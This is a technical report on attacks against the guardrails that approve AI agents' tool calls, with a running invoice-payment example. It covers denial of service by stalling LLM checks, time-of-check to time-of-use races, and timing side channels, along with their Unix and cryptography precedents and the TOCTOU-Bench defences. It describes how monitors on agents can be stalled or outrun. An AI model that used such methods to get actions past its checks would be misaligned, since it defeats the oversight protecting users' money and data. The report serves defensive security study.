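# Attacks on the software that checks AI agents' actions: resource exhaustion, race conditions and timing side channels

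## How an agent's actions are checked, and how the check can be attacked

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (a function such as "send payment" or "run this shell command") and supplies the arguments. The surrounding program executes the request and returns the result to the model. Models make mistakes, and agents read web pages, e-mails and files written by strangers, so developers often add a guardrail, a program that examines a proposed action and allows or blocks it before it runs. The guardrail's decision on an action is called the verdict.

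Most research on guardrails is about whether their verdicts are right. But a guardrail is also software that takes time and computing resources to run, and attackers can exploit this without changing its verdicts. They can overload the guardrail, wait for a verdict and then change the facts it was based on, or infer secrets from how long the verdict took.

### One payment, from request to transfer

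Suppose a company tells its agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 900 pounds. Company policy allows the payment only while the accounts database shows a manager's approval. The agent opens the invoice, a PDF that the supplier wrote, and its model proposes a tool call to pay the supplier 900 pounds against that invoice number. The surrounding program holds the call and passes it to the guardrail, which looks up the approval, finds it and returns "allow". The program then releases the call to the payment tool, which instructs the bank. The commit is this last moment, when the action takes lasting effect.

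The payload is the data that the action or a document carries into the guardrail. Here it includes the amount, the invoice number and, in some designs, the full text of the PDF. The supplier wrote part of this data and may be dishonest.

### Three kinds of guardrail

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts guardrails into three kinds, which differ in what they read and how much computation each verdict takes.

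A rule-based gate consists of fixed code or rules and calls no language model at run time. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define theirs as a function, g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}, that reads data but writes none. They tested four such gates on an agent handling simulated airline bookings, where the tools would carry out any well-formed request even if airline policy forbade it. The gates raised the share of tasks that a cheap model completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. Predictable code can still encode a bad rule. One gate was right all 161 times it fired, but another was right only 5% of the time it fired. A gate for the invoice would need a few lines of code to look up the approval and compare the amounts, but it could not check whether the invoice makes sense given what the user asked for.

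A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score text for harm. The guardrail compares the score with a threshold and returns a label. Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety models, works roughly this way. A classifier can handle wording that no rule anticipated, but only within the categories of harm that its developers chose.

In an LLM guardrail, a large language model reads the agent's context (the user's request, the documents the agent has read, earlier actions and the proposed one) and writes an analysis before its verdict. Zhou and colleagues write this response as r = (φ, v), where φ is the analysis and v the verdict. The analysis lets the guardrail weigh intent and circumstance, but it also uses most of the computation, because a language model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and the computation grows roughly with the number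 of tokens.

The published timings come from different machines and tasks, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable. Rule-based decisions in *AgentWall* (2026) took 0.198 milliseconds on average over a handful of test actions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) allows a closer comparison because its two guardrails ran on the same model of graphics card. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds per step and wrote three tokens, while an LLM guardrail took 1.57 seconds and wrote 78. The agent being checked took 3.75 seconds per step. The LLM evaluator in *Parallax* (2026) took a median of 2.1 seconds, but one check in a hundred took 4.8 seconds or more.

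The monetary cost of checking matters less at these volumes. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), an LLM guardrail made 7.8 decisions per coding task and added 0.36 US cents to the task's cost, or about a twentieth of a cent per decision. It also increased the average task time from 60 seconds to 108.

Anyone assessing the risk of overload needs to know whether a language model runs during the check, and a guardrail's label can be misleading about this. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which timed guardrails for simulated robots, classifies RoboSafe as "rule-based" although it uses a language model to reason about every low-level action. RoboSafe took 22.81 seconds per episode, while a system of pure rules took almost no time.

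Designers often chain the kinds of check together so that the slowest one runs rarely. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) sends only 3.1% of action decisions to its LLM judge. Each call to the judge takes about 1.2 seconds, but the average delay over a whole run is 0.073 seconds. That average is for ordinary traffic, and an attacker who can steer more actions to the judge could raise it.

### Models as approvers in commercial coding agents

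Coding agents used to stop and ask a person before risky steps. By November 2026 several of them let a model answer instead.

According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, start in "auto mode" by default. The user's own rules apply first. Read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory then pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to a second model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic calls this model a classifier, though it combines features of two of the kinds above. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in which the model is told to err towards blocking and first outputs a single token, yes or no. The model writes out its reasoning and decides again only if that token flags the action.

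The editor Cursor has a similar sequence. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, calls on the user's allowlist run at once, other shell commands run where possible in a sandbox (an environment with restricted access to files and the network), and a classifier reviews the rest. This has been the recommended default since May 2026, and the classifier runs on small models, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Microsoft is more cautious with VS Code, where manual approval remains the default. Its *Manage approvals and permissions* also lists an "Assisted permissions" level, in which an LLM judge assesses each tool call.

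OpenAI's Codex offers a separate reviewer agent for actions that need to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside the company, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven.

These products differ in how much text from outsiders reaches the approving model. Claude Code removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, before sending requests to its classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer sees relevant tool outputs. Cursor's classifier can open files on the user's machine. If these products paid invoices, the supplier's wording could reach the Codex reviewer directly, but it would reach Claude Code's classifier mainly when the agent copied it into the tool call.

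### Wrong verdicts and working verdicts

A dishonest supplier could write in the PDF that the manager has already approved the payment by telephone. If an LLM guardrail allows the payment because of this claim, the supplier has caused a failure of judgement. Vendors measure such failures. Anthropic found that its two-stage check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped the user's wishes, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Trębacz and colleagues report that the Codex reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases (attacks that hide instructions in content the agent reads), but that testers still found ways to mislead it.

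All of these figures measure whether a guardrail's verdicts are correct. A guardrail could score 100% on every one and still take ten minutes to check a malicious invoice, or approve a payment when that approval will be invalid a second later.

Persuading an LLM guardrail and exploiting its implementation overlap somewhat, because text that slows the guardrail down, like text that persuades it, takes effect when the guardrail reads it. Zhou and colleagues' success criterion separates the two well enough, because it counts an attack as successful if the guardrail uses excessive computation, even when the guardrail correctly blocks the action.

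### What the invoice check has to guarantee

To handle the payment correctly, the check needs a correct rule about approvals and must finish in time to be useful. If it hangs, the agent stops, and neither the supplier nor anyone behind it in the queue gets paid. Making a system too slow or too busy to serve its legitimate users is called denial of service. The usual measure is amplification, the time or computation a check takes under attack divided by what it takes on a comparable harmless input. Zhou and colleagues recorded delays of up to 148 times the normal one.

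The verdict must also still be correct when the payment is made. Suppose the guardrail finds the manager's approval at 10:00:00, the manager withdraws it one second later, and the payment tool instructs the bank at 10:00:02. The verdict was correct when it was given, but the payment is unauthorised. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a program checks a condition and then relies on the result after the condition has changed. The flaw can also cause a double payment if two agents each find the same invoice unpaid, receive a correct "allow", and pay it.

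The race window is the time between a check and the action that relies on it, and slow guardrails widen it. If the guardrail reads the approval when it starts, the approval has about ten thousand times longer to change during a 2.1-second check than during a 0.2-millisecond one. Denial of service that slows the guardrail can therefore make a TOCTOU (time-of-check to time-of-use) attack easier.

Anthropic's documentation describes two such cases. Claude Code can deny an action if a hook (a user-attached script) alters the action's input after the server's review, and when the user switches permission mode, it discards a pending verdict that no longer applies. Both cases involve changes within the coding session. An approval that lapses in another company system needs a different safeguard, such as a version check on the data at the moment of payment.

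Finally, the guardrail's behaviour must not reveal rules or data that the company keeps secret. Suppose the accounts department keeps a confidential list of suppliers under investigation for fraud, and the guardrail runs an extra lookup for anyone on it. Even if every payment went through, verdicts on listed suppliers would arrive slightly later, and someone who timed them could learn who is on the list. A side channel is a leak through a by-product of a computation instead of its official output. If the by-product is the time the computation takes, the leak is a timing side channel.

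How much this matters depends on what is secret. Anyone can print Claude Code's default rules with a single command, and OpenAI publishes the Codex reviewer's policy. The rules a customer adds and the records a guardrail reads are more worth protecting.

### Who the attacker may be

Four kinds of people or programs could interfere with the invoice check, each from a different position.

| Attacker | Controls | Can observe | Main threat |
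|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a page or file that the agent reads (here, the supplier) | The document's wording and size | Whether and when the payment arrives | Denial of service |
| Another customer on the same guardrail server | The number, size and timing of its own requests | Its own response times | Denial of service, timing side channel |
| Concurrent process (another program or agent with access to the accounts) | Changes to the approval or the invoice record, and their timing | The records open to it | TOCTOU |
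| Requesting user | The request and the number of repeats | The verdict, any stated reason, the response time | Timing side channel |

The first row matches the attacker in Zhou and colleagues. This attacker can plant text where an agent may later read it, but cannot see the guardrail's instructions, choose the user's task or make the agent visit a particular page. After planting the text, the attacker can observe only delays, timeouts and whether the action eventually succeeds. One malicious document can still delay all the agents that share a guardrail, because they also share its queue.

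The second row assumes a shared server. This is realistic, since Cursor runs its classifier on its own backend and Anthropic is moving review onto its servers. That doesn't establish that one customer's load delays another customer's checks on those services. The concurrent process doesn't have to be malicious, since a manager who changes her mind at the wrong moment has the same effect as an attacker who times the change.

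### When the check does not finish

If the guardrail crashes or exceeds its time limit, the surrounding program must still either allow or block the 900-pound payment. A fail-open system allows an action when its check does not finish, so the payment goes out whether or not the approval is valid. A fail-closed system blocks the action, which protects the money but may delay payment to an honest supplier.

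Both fail-open and fail-closed checks exist in practice. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open. If a gate's code raises an error, the program logs it and lets the call through, so bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. Claude Code is fail-closed under server review. It denies any action that comes back without a verdict and can stop the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row. Codex reports a timeout to its main agent separately from a denial and includes a notice that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

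Neither setting defeats an attacker who can stall the check, because stalling gets a forbidden payment through a fail-open guardrail and stops permitted payments at a fail-closed one. Zhou and colleagues raise the same objection to hard limits on how much a guardrail may write, since such a limit only replaces an endless check with one of these two failures.

Handing the stalled payment to a person is a weak safeguard when approval requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval prompts. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. These rates may understate how often a finance manager who approves three payments a day would catch a bad one, because Anthropic was arguing for its own product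 and the testers were not working on their own projects.

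## 1972 to 2024: races, overload and timing before AI agents

Software that decides what other software may do is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts how to do this safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the panel worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's data. An agent that has read a hostile document poses a similar problem, since it holds real permissions and its next request may serve whoever wrote the document.

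### The reference monitor

The panel proposed a reference monitor, which validates every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson set three conditions for the hardware and software that enforce the table:

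- They must be tamperproof.
- They must always be invoked.
- They must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

No commercial system of the time met the conditions. Anderson gives the example of the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor would not have met the conditions either, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

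A rule-based agent guardrail of a few dozen lines can be small enough to verify by the same standard, but an LLM guardrail can't, because nobody can test a large model on every context it might read. Anderson also says that any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamperproof and verifiable. By that reasoning, the shell commands on a Cursor user's allowlist are as much a part of the guardrail as the classifier is, because they run without review.

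All three attack classes in this report fall outside Anderson's conditions. A mechanism can satisfy all the conditions and still take an hour to return a decision, because they set no deadline. It can also return a correct decision that becomes wrong before anyone acts on it, or take longer over some decisions than others. The conditions come closest to covering races, because Anderson wanted hardware to validate each reference as the program made it, which leaves almost no time between check and access. That protection is lost when one piece of software checks and another acts later. Anderson's list of omissions includes user authentication, physical security, communications and hardware faults, but does not mention these three problems.

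### The access-then-open race

The best-studied race comes from Unix. A Unix program normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, but a "setuid" program runs with those of its owner. If the owner is root, the administrator's account, the program can open any file on the machine, so it must avoid opening files for a user who has no right to them. In 1979 Unix gained `access`, a system call (a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system) that checks whether the user may use a named file. If the check passes, the program calls `open`.

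In 1996 Bishop and Dilger, in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, analysed what can happen between the two calls. One of their examples is xterm, a terminal program that ran as root in several versions and could log a session to a file of the user's choice, here `/tmp/X`:

1. The program calls `access` on `/tmp/X`. The name refers to the user's own file, so the kernel answers yes.
2. The user deletes that file and attaches the name `/tmp/X` to the system's password file.
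3. The program calls `open` on `/tmp/X`. The kernel looks up the name again, finds the password file and opens it, because the program has root's permissions.
4. The program writes the user's session into the password file.

The kernel answered both calls correctly. The error lies in the program's assumption that one name would refer to one file throughout.

Bishop and Dilger give two conditions for an exploitable race. The programming condition holds if the program leaves an interval between two operations and the second relies on the first. The environmental condition holds if an attacker can use that interval to change what the program relies on. Removing either condition prevents the attack. The invoice check from the previous section meets both, since the approval can change between the guardrail's lookup and the payment.

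One way to remove the programming condition is to stop using names. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a reference that stays bound to that particular file whatever happens to the name. If the check and the use both go through the descriptor, nobody can swap the file. (Its contents can still change, which matters if the program has checked the contents.)

These races are hard to find by inspection. Bishop and Dilger ran a prototype scanner on the mail program sendmail, and it reported 24 suspicious intervals. Manual analysis showed that five were real, including a previously unknown flaw that let a user loosen the permissions on protected files. The next version of sendmail fixed this flaw by changing permissions through a file descriptor on systems that allow it. A better scanner would reduce the false alarms, but Bishop and Dilger also show that no procedure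 can decide, for every program, whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this kind.

### Why checking again did not help

Programmers who could not change the kernel still wanted a safe way to use `access`. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, first proved that no fixed sequence of name-based checks could be safe within the existing interface. Their proof assumes that the attacker can win every race. The attacker puts a permitted file in place just before each check and a forbidden one just after it. Every check is then made on the permitted file and every other operation acts on the same forbidden file, so the program finds no inconsistency, however many checks it makes. They note that the argument also applies to any other system that cannot check a resource and acquire it in one atomic operation, a single step that nothing else can interrupt.

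They then dropped the assumption that the attacker always wins. In their defence the program calls `access` and `open` as usual, then repeats the pair *k* more times, verifying each time that it has opened the same file as before. That makes 2*k* + 2 calls with 2*k* + 1 gaps between them. The attacker has to show the permitted file to every `access` and the forbidden file to every `open`, and so must win a race in every gap. If the chance of winning one race is *p* and the races are independent, the chance of winning them all is about

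*p*^(2*k* + 1).

With *k* = 7, their suggested setting, there are 15 races. At *p* = 0.1 the attack would succeed once in 10^15 attempts.

Dean and Hu measured success rates far below *p* = 0.1 on machines with one processor. Against the ordinary, unrepeated pair of calls, a carefully tuned attack succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on a 500 MHz FreeBSD machine and 1,316 times in a million on a Sun workstation from the early 1990s. They suggested that the attack succeeded less often on the newer machine because processors had become much faster, while operating systems still switched between programs every few tens of milliseconds. A modern program therefore usually finished both calls before another program ran. They also recommended adding random delays before each call, so that an attacker could not predict when to make the swap.

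A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) broke the defence in a paper also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. At *k* = 7, their attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. Each trial required winning 15 races, so the 92% success rate on FreeBSD means that the attacker won each race about 99.4% of the time.

The formula was right, but the attacker could control *p*. Borisov and colleagues raised it in two ways. They slowed the victim by giving it file names that passed through very deep directory structures, up to 80,000 directories for a single call on Linux. Some of the directory data was almost certain to be on disk instead of in memory, and while the disk fetched it, the operating system suspended the victim and let the attacker run. They also synchronized their attack with the victim by watching each link's last-read time,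 which Unix records, to detect when a call had begun. Random delays give little protection against an attacker who can see each call start.

The attack still worked with more than 100 rounds of repetition, and it also worked against a variant in which the program made its calls in random order. Borisov and colleagues argued that faster processors would not make races harder to win, because their attack exploited the gap in speed between processors and disks, which was growing. They concluded that privileged programs should never use `access`.

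Repeating a guardrail's check has the same weakness if an attacker can influence how long the check takes or see when it starts. The fixes still used in Unix make the check and the use inseparable. Dean and Hu thought the simplest kernel change would be an option that makes `open` apply the real user's permissions, so that one call both checks and opens. Lilienthal and Hong, who extended the study of these races to AI agents in *Mind the Gap* (2025), note that agents lack traditional atomic operations.

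### Optimistic concurrency control and version numbers

The same problem occurs in databases even when all the users are honest. Two clerks may read the same balance and each write back a figure that ignores the other's change. One solution is to lock the record so that nobody else can alter it until the first clerk has finished. Locks are awkward when the work between reading and writing is slow. A lock held during a two-second LLM check would make everyone else wait two seconds, and a guardrail that crashed might leave the record locked.

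In 1981 H. T. Kung and John Robinson proposed optimistic concurrency control, an alternative to locking based on the assumption that conflicts are rare. A transaction (a group of database operations that must succeed or fail together) reads what it needs without locks and prepares its changes on private copies. Before it writes them, a validation step checks for conflicting changes by other transactions. If there are any, the transaction discards its work and starts again; otherwise it writes its changes.

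A common way to detect the conflict is a state version, a number or hash that changes whenever the data changes. Suppose the manager's approval for the 900-pound invoice is at version 41 when the guardrail reads it. The payment request then includes the condition "only if the approval is still at version 41". If the manager has since withdrawn the approval, the record is at version 42, so the system refuses the request and the guardrail has to check again. The version checks proposed for agents in 2026 apply this idea.

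This check differs from the repeated checks that Borisov and colleagues defeated because the final comparison and the write form one atomic step, leaving no gap for an attacker to exploit. If the payment tool compared the versions and paid a moment later, an attacker would again have a gap to exploit, though a shorter one. The check never approves a payment on stale facts, but an attacker who can keep changing the record can force the transaction to restart indefinitely, and the payment may never go through.

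Version records can also expose changes that someone has since undone. In remote attestation, a small device, such as an electricity meter, must prove to a central computer that its software is unmodified. Malicious code can evade this check by erasing itself beforehand and returning afterwards. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) proposes a small piece of hardware that logs the latest modification of the device's program memory and protects the log from the device's own software. The central computer can then verify both what the current software is and how long it has been in place. The log also makes the check's running time constant, whereas before it grew in proportion to the memory checked.

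### Overload from a small input

The simplest denial-of-service attack is a flood, in which the attacker sends more requests than the server can handle. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described a kind that needs fewer requests, the algorithmic complexity attack, which uses inputs of ordinary size that make a program run at its slowest. Many algorithms are fast on average but very slow in the worst case, and programmers tend to plan for the average.

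Their main example was the hash table, one of the most common data structures in software. A hash table stores items in numbered buckets, and a hash function calculates each item's bucket from its name. If there are enough buckets and the names are spread evenly among them, each bucket holds about one item. Adding an item then takes roughly one step, so adding *n* items takes about *n* steps.

If every name falls into the same bucket, the program has to compare each new item with all those already there. The second item needs one comparison, the third needs two, and the last needs *n* − 1. The total is

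0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2,

or about half of *n* squared. For *n* = 10,000 this is 49,995,000 comparisons in place of about 10,000 steps, an amplification of roughly 5,000. At 100 nanoseconds a step, a task that should take one millisecond takes five seconds. Doubling the number of items doubles the normal work but quadruples the work under attack.

Crosby and Wallach's targets included Bro, a program that inspects network traffic for signs of intrusion. Traffic well within the network's capacity could overload Bro, causing it to miss much of what it was supposed to inspect. Bro is perhaps the closest early parallel to an overloaded guardrail, because it had to process whatever a stranger sent in order to judge it.

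One remedy for the hash table is a secret random value in the hash function, which prevents outsiders from predicting which names will collide. Another is a balanced tree, which keeps its items in order and needs at most about 14 comparisons to find a place among 10,000 items, so adding them all takes at most about 140,000. A third is a limit on the number of items. Cutting the limit tenfold, from 10,000 to 1,000, reduces the hash table's worst case about a hundredfold, from about 50 million comparisons to 499,500.

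The last remedy depends on larger inputs causing more work. That relationship is much weaker in an LLM guardrail, where a short document can trigger a long analysis.

### Secrets in the timing

Work on timing leaks began with military systems like those Anderson's panel had in mind. Digital Equipment Corporation built a security kernel for its VAX computers that gave users separate virtual machines on shared hardware, a design the panel had recommended exploring. The kernel could stop a program with access to secret files from sending data to a program without that access. But the first program could still keep the shared hardware busy or leave it idle, and the second could detect the pattern by timing its own work.

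In 1991 Wei-Ming Hu, who worked on the VAX kernel, described a countermeasure called fuzzy time, which added noise to every clock a program could read. The receiving program could no longer measure short intervals accurately, so it took longer to pick up each bit of the message. Fuzzy time slowed the leak but did not stop it, because the receiver could still average over many signals.

Jitter, the random delay that a server adds to a response to obscure how long it really took, descends from this idea but is harder to make effective. Hu could add noise to the clocks because the spying program ran on his machine. Someone timing a guardrail over a network uses their own clock, so the guardrail's operator can only add noise to the response times.

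Hu's two programs cooperated, but in 1996 Paul Kocher showed that timing can also leak secrets from a program that isn't cooperating with the attacker. Encryption systems such as RSA raise a number to a secret power. A straightforward program works through the binary digits of that power one at a time, with an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. If every multiplication took the same time, the total would reveal little more than how many 1s the key contains. But the time also depends on the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess one digit, calculate which inputs ought to take longer if the guess is right, and compare this with the measured times. A correct guess fits the measurements better than a wrong one. The attacker can therefore recover a 1,024-digit binary key one digit at a time, instead of trying up to 2^1024 possible keys.

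In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh showed that timing attacks could work against web servers. From another machine on the same local network, they recovered the private key of a server that used OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Many people had thought timing attacks threatened smart cards and other simple devices more than web servers, where other work and network delays would hide such small differences. But Brumley and Boneh could average out this natural noise over many requests, so it protected the server about as little as fuzzy time would have.

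The standard remedy in cryptography is blinding, which Kocher had already suggested. The server combines each incoming number with a random one before the secret calculation and removes its effect afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows which numbers the server is multiplying. This removes the connection between the attacker's input and the running time, whereas jitter only makes it harder to detect. A guardrail that checks suppliers against a confidential list of suspects could aim for a similar effect by doing the same work for every supplier, listed or not.

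### An overload that wins a race

Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) combined an algorithmic complexity attack with a race condition. Unix kernels keep recently used file names in a hash table to speed up lookups, and any user who can create files can add names to it. The attack on this table slowed a victim program's lookups, which lengthened the time between the program's check of a file and its use of that file. Borisov and colleagues had needed a slow disk to widen this race window, but Cai, Gui and Johnson widened it with extra computation.

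The attack by Cai and colleagues broke two defences against file races. One was a probabilistic scheme that Dan Tsafrir and colleagues published in 2008. The other, from Tsyrklevich and Yee's *Dynamic Detection and Prevention of Race Conditions in File Accesses* (2003), tracked file operations inside the kernel and looked for interference between programs. Cai and colleagues argued that any such detector must either have a model of the programs it protects or protect them imperfectly, because an operation that breaks one program's assumptions may be harmless to another. Their techniques worked on several versions of Unix, on both single-processor and multiprocessor machines. The researchers advised programmers to rely only on methods that are provably free of races.

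## 2025: state that changes between the check and the action

On Unix, the gap between checking a file and opening it usually lasted a small fraction of a second, and attackers had to work to lengthen it. An agent leaves a gap of a second or so between most of its steps even when no attacker is delaying it, because a language model has to read the result of one tool call before it can write the next.

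Suppose the company's agent looks up the supplier's bank details before it pays the 900 pounds. The surrounding program passes the details to the model, the model writes a payment request token by token, the guardrail examines the request, and the payment tool instructs the bank. If the supplier corrects a mistyped account number during those steps, the money goes to the wrong account, because the details are not looked up again.

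Inside a single database, a transaction would catch the change. But an agent's tools often belong to separate services (here an accounts system and a bank), and each tool call is a separate request. No transaction spans them, so nothing can lock the bank details until the payment has gone out, or cancel the payment if the details change. Lilienthal and Hong add that the older defences rely on a program having fixed code and a fixed order of operations. An agent plans a new sequence of calls for each request, so nobody can search the sequence for races in advance in the way that Bishop and Dilger searched sendmail.

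In the published logs of two tasks, nearly all of the race window was time the model spent choosing its next call. Choosing a call took between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds, while carrying one out took about a tenth of a second or less.

There is little research on this problem. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) lists two papers on it. One is Lilienthal and Hong's, which the survey calls the first dedicated study, and the other concerns web pages that change before a browser agent acts on them.

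### TOCTOU-Bench

Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, an existing test suite in which agents handle simulated banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. Each task has an instruction in ordinary language and a reference sequence of tool calls that completes it. They kept 66 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, removing those about prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, since a race needs both a check and a use.

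They then went through the 66 tasks by hand. They counted a task as vulnerable if an early call reads something, a later call depends on it staying the same, and it could change between the two calls. Of the 66 tasks, 56 were vulnerable.

That is a count of opportunities, made without considering who could change the data, how often it changes or how much harm would follow, so a reply to a Slack message can count the same as a bank transfer. Lilienthal and Hong also report no attacks on the tasks. Their figures show that ordinary office work contains many reads followed by dependent writes, but they don't measure how often an attacker would profit from such a pair.

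### Rewriting the request and watching the calls

In the first defence, a language model rewrites the user's request before the agent makes a plan. For example, "check whether the user has permission, then delete their folder" becomes an instruction to delete the folder only if the user has permission at the moment of deletion. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced vulnerable plans for 55 of the 66 tasks without rewriting and 53 with it. Rewriting did not make any safe task vulnerable.

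Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were already so explicit that the planner had little choice of tools, and that vaguer requests would benefit more. The rewritten sentence asks for an atomic operation, but an agent with separate tools for looking up permissions and deleting folders still has to call them one after the other.

The second defence, state integrity monitoring, uses GPT-4o to read the tool descriptions in advance and label every ordered pair of tools that could form a check followed by a use. The monitor then tracks the agent's calls as they happen. When the agent attempts the second call in a labelled pair, the monitor halts that call and alerts the user.

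It missed most of the vulnerable sequences, catching 25% of those among AgentDojo's reference sequences and 14% of those among the sequences the agent planned itself. Lilienthal and Hong attribute this to the labelling, which used only tool descriptions, whereas they also considered the request and the plan when labelling by hand. The labelling instructions may also have contributed, since they limited GPT-4o to flagging pairs of calls that touch the same or overlapping data. Reading an approval in the accounts system and then instructing the bank to pay might well not qualify, even though the payment depends entirely on the approval.

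### Fused tools

The third defence removes the model's step between the two calls. When the monitor recognises a risky pair of calls, it replaces the second with a fused tool, which performs the read and the write together in ordinary code. Lilienthal and Hong tested fusing by itself only in the Slack environment, where the average time between the two calls fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

They describe the fused tools as atomic, but another program could still change the data during the remaining 0.07 seconds.

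The paper's log shows a second difficulty, in a task where the agent must find the Slack channel in which Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The agent listed the channels, read the messages in four of them, chose one and wrote its reply. The monitor then flagged the pair "list channels, send message" and substituted a fused tool that lists the channels again and sends the reply immediately. But the reply depended on Alice's message, which the agent had read after first listing the channels, and the fused tool's name refers only to the channels. The substitution shortened the measured window, but the reply still relied on the agent's earlier reading of the message.

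Fusing helps most when a programmer can write the condition into the tool. For example, a tool can look up the manager's approval and pay only if it finds it, with no model between the two steps. Such a tool is in effect a small rule-based gate joined to the payment. A programmer can't do the same for "pay if the supplier's e-mail sounds genuine", because a model has to read the e-mail and judge it.

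### What fell from 12% to 8%

Lilienthal and Hong also ran the three defences together on all 66 tasks. They report that 8% of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made) contained a vulnerability, down from 12%. On 66 tasks, that is about five trajectories instead of about eight.

The 12% figure for executed trajectories is hard to reconcile with the earlier count. If 55 of the agent's 66 plans were vulnerable, that is 83%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

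One explanation fits the published numbers, though Lilienthal and Hong do not give it. The 12% may be the share of trajectories in which the automatic monitor raised an alarm. The monitor caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences, which is about eight. Its false alarms can be worked out from another figure they report, the area under the curve (AUC), a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a detector that only answers yes or no,

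AUC = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

An AUC of 0.57 and a true positive rate of 14% imply a false positive rate of zero. In that case, the monitor would have raised about eight alarms in 66 tasks, or 12%.

If that is right, the fall to 8% means the monitor raised about three fewer alarms once a model had rewritten the requests. A monitor that misses six out of seven vulnerable sequences provides weak evidence that vulnerabilities have become rarer. The evidence that the time window shrank is much stronger, because Lilienthal and Hong measured it directly. In the combined test, the window fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

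### How much a shorter window is worth

The value of a shorter window depends on why the data changes. Take first the case where nobody is attacking and changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per second. Divide a window of *w* seconds into *n* equal slices. If the slices are short, the chance of a change in any one of them is about *rw*/*n*, so the chance of no change in the whole window is about (1 − *rw*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rw*). The chance of at least one change is therefore

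1 − exp(−*rw*).

With one change every ten seconds, *r* is 0.1. The chance of a change during the original 1.70-second window is 1 − exp(−0.17), or 15.6%. For the fused tool's 0.07-second window, it is 1 − exp(−0.007), or 0.7%. The chance is nearly proportional to the window's length when the window is much shorter than the time between changes, so a window 24 times shorter makes the chance about 22 times lower.

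One change every ten seconds might be realistic for a busy ticket counter, but a manager's approval of an invoice changes far less often, so the table adds a rate of one change a day. It also adds two longer windows. The first is the agent's 1.70 seconds plus a 2.1-second check, the median for the LLM evaluator in *Parallax*. The second is an overnight wait for a person to approve the action.

| Race window | One change every 10 seconds | One change a day |
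|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds (fused tool) | 0.7% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1.70 seconds (separate calls) | 15.6% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 3.80 seconds (separate calls plus an LLM check) | 31.6% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 12 hours (overnight approval) | practically certain | 39% |

For slowly changing records, then, accidental conflicts are rare during the model's few seconds of work, and long waits for people matter much more. Agent software makes such waits easy to add. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* explains how to pause a run when an action needs approval, store its state and resume it after a person decides. In the guide's example, an agent asks to cancel an order, the program approves the request, and the resumed run cancels the order. The sample code does not check the order again before cancelling it, so if the order shipped during the wait, the approval would be based on outdated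 information.

The formula is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, because it assumes that changes are unrelated to what the agent is doing. An attacker who can see the agent read the record, and can change it before the agent acts, succeeds every time. Success then depends on whether the attacker can react within the window, not on the rate *r*, and a program can react in much less than 1.70 seconds. A window of 0.07 seconds is harder to exploit, but the attacker may not have to wait for the last read. In the coffee-mug task, about two seconds passed between the first listing of the channels and the reply, so anyone who could see that first call would have had advance warning.

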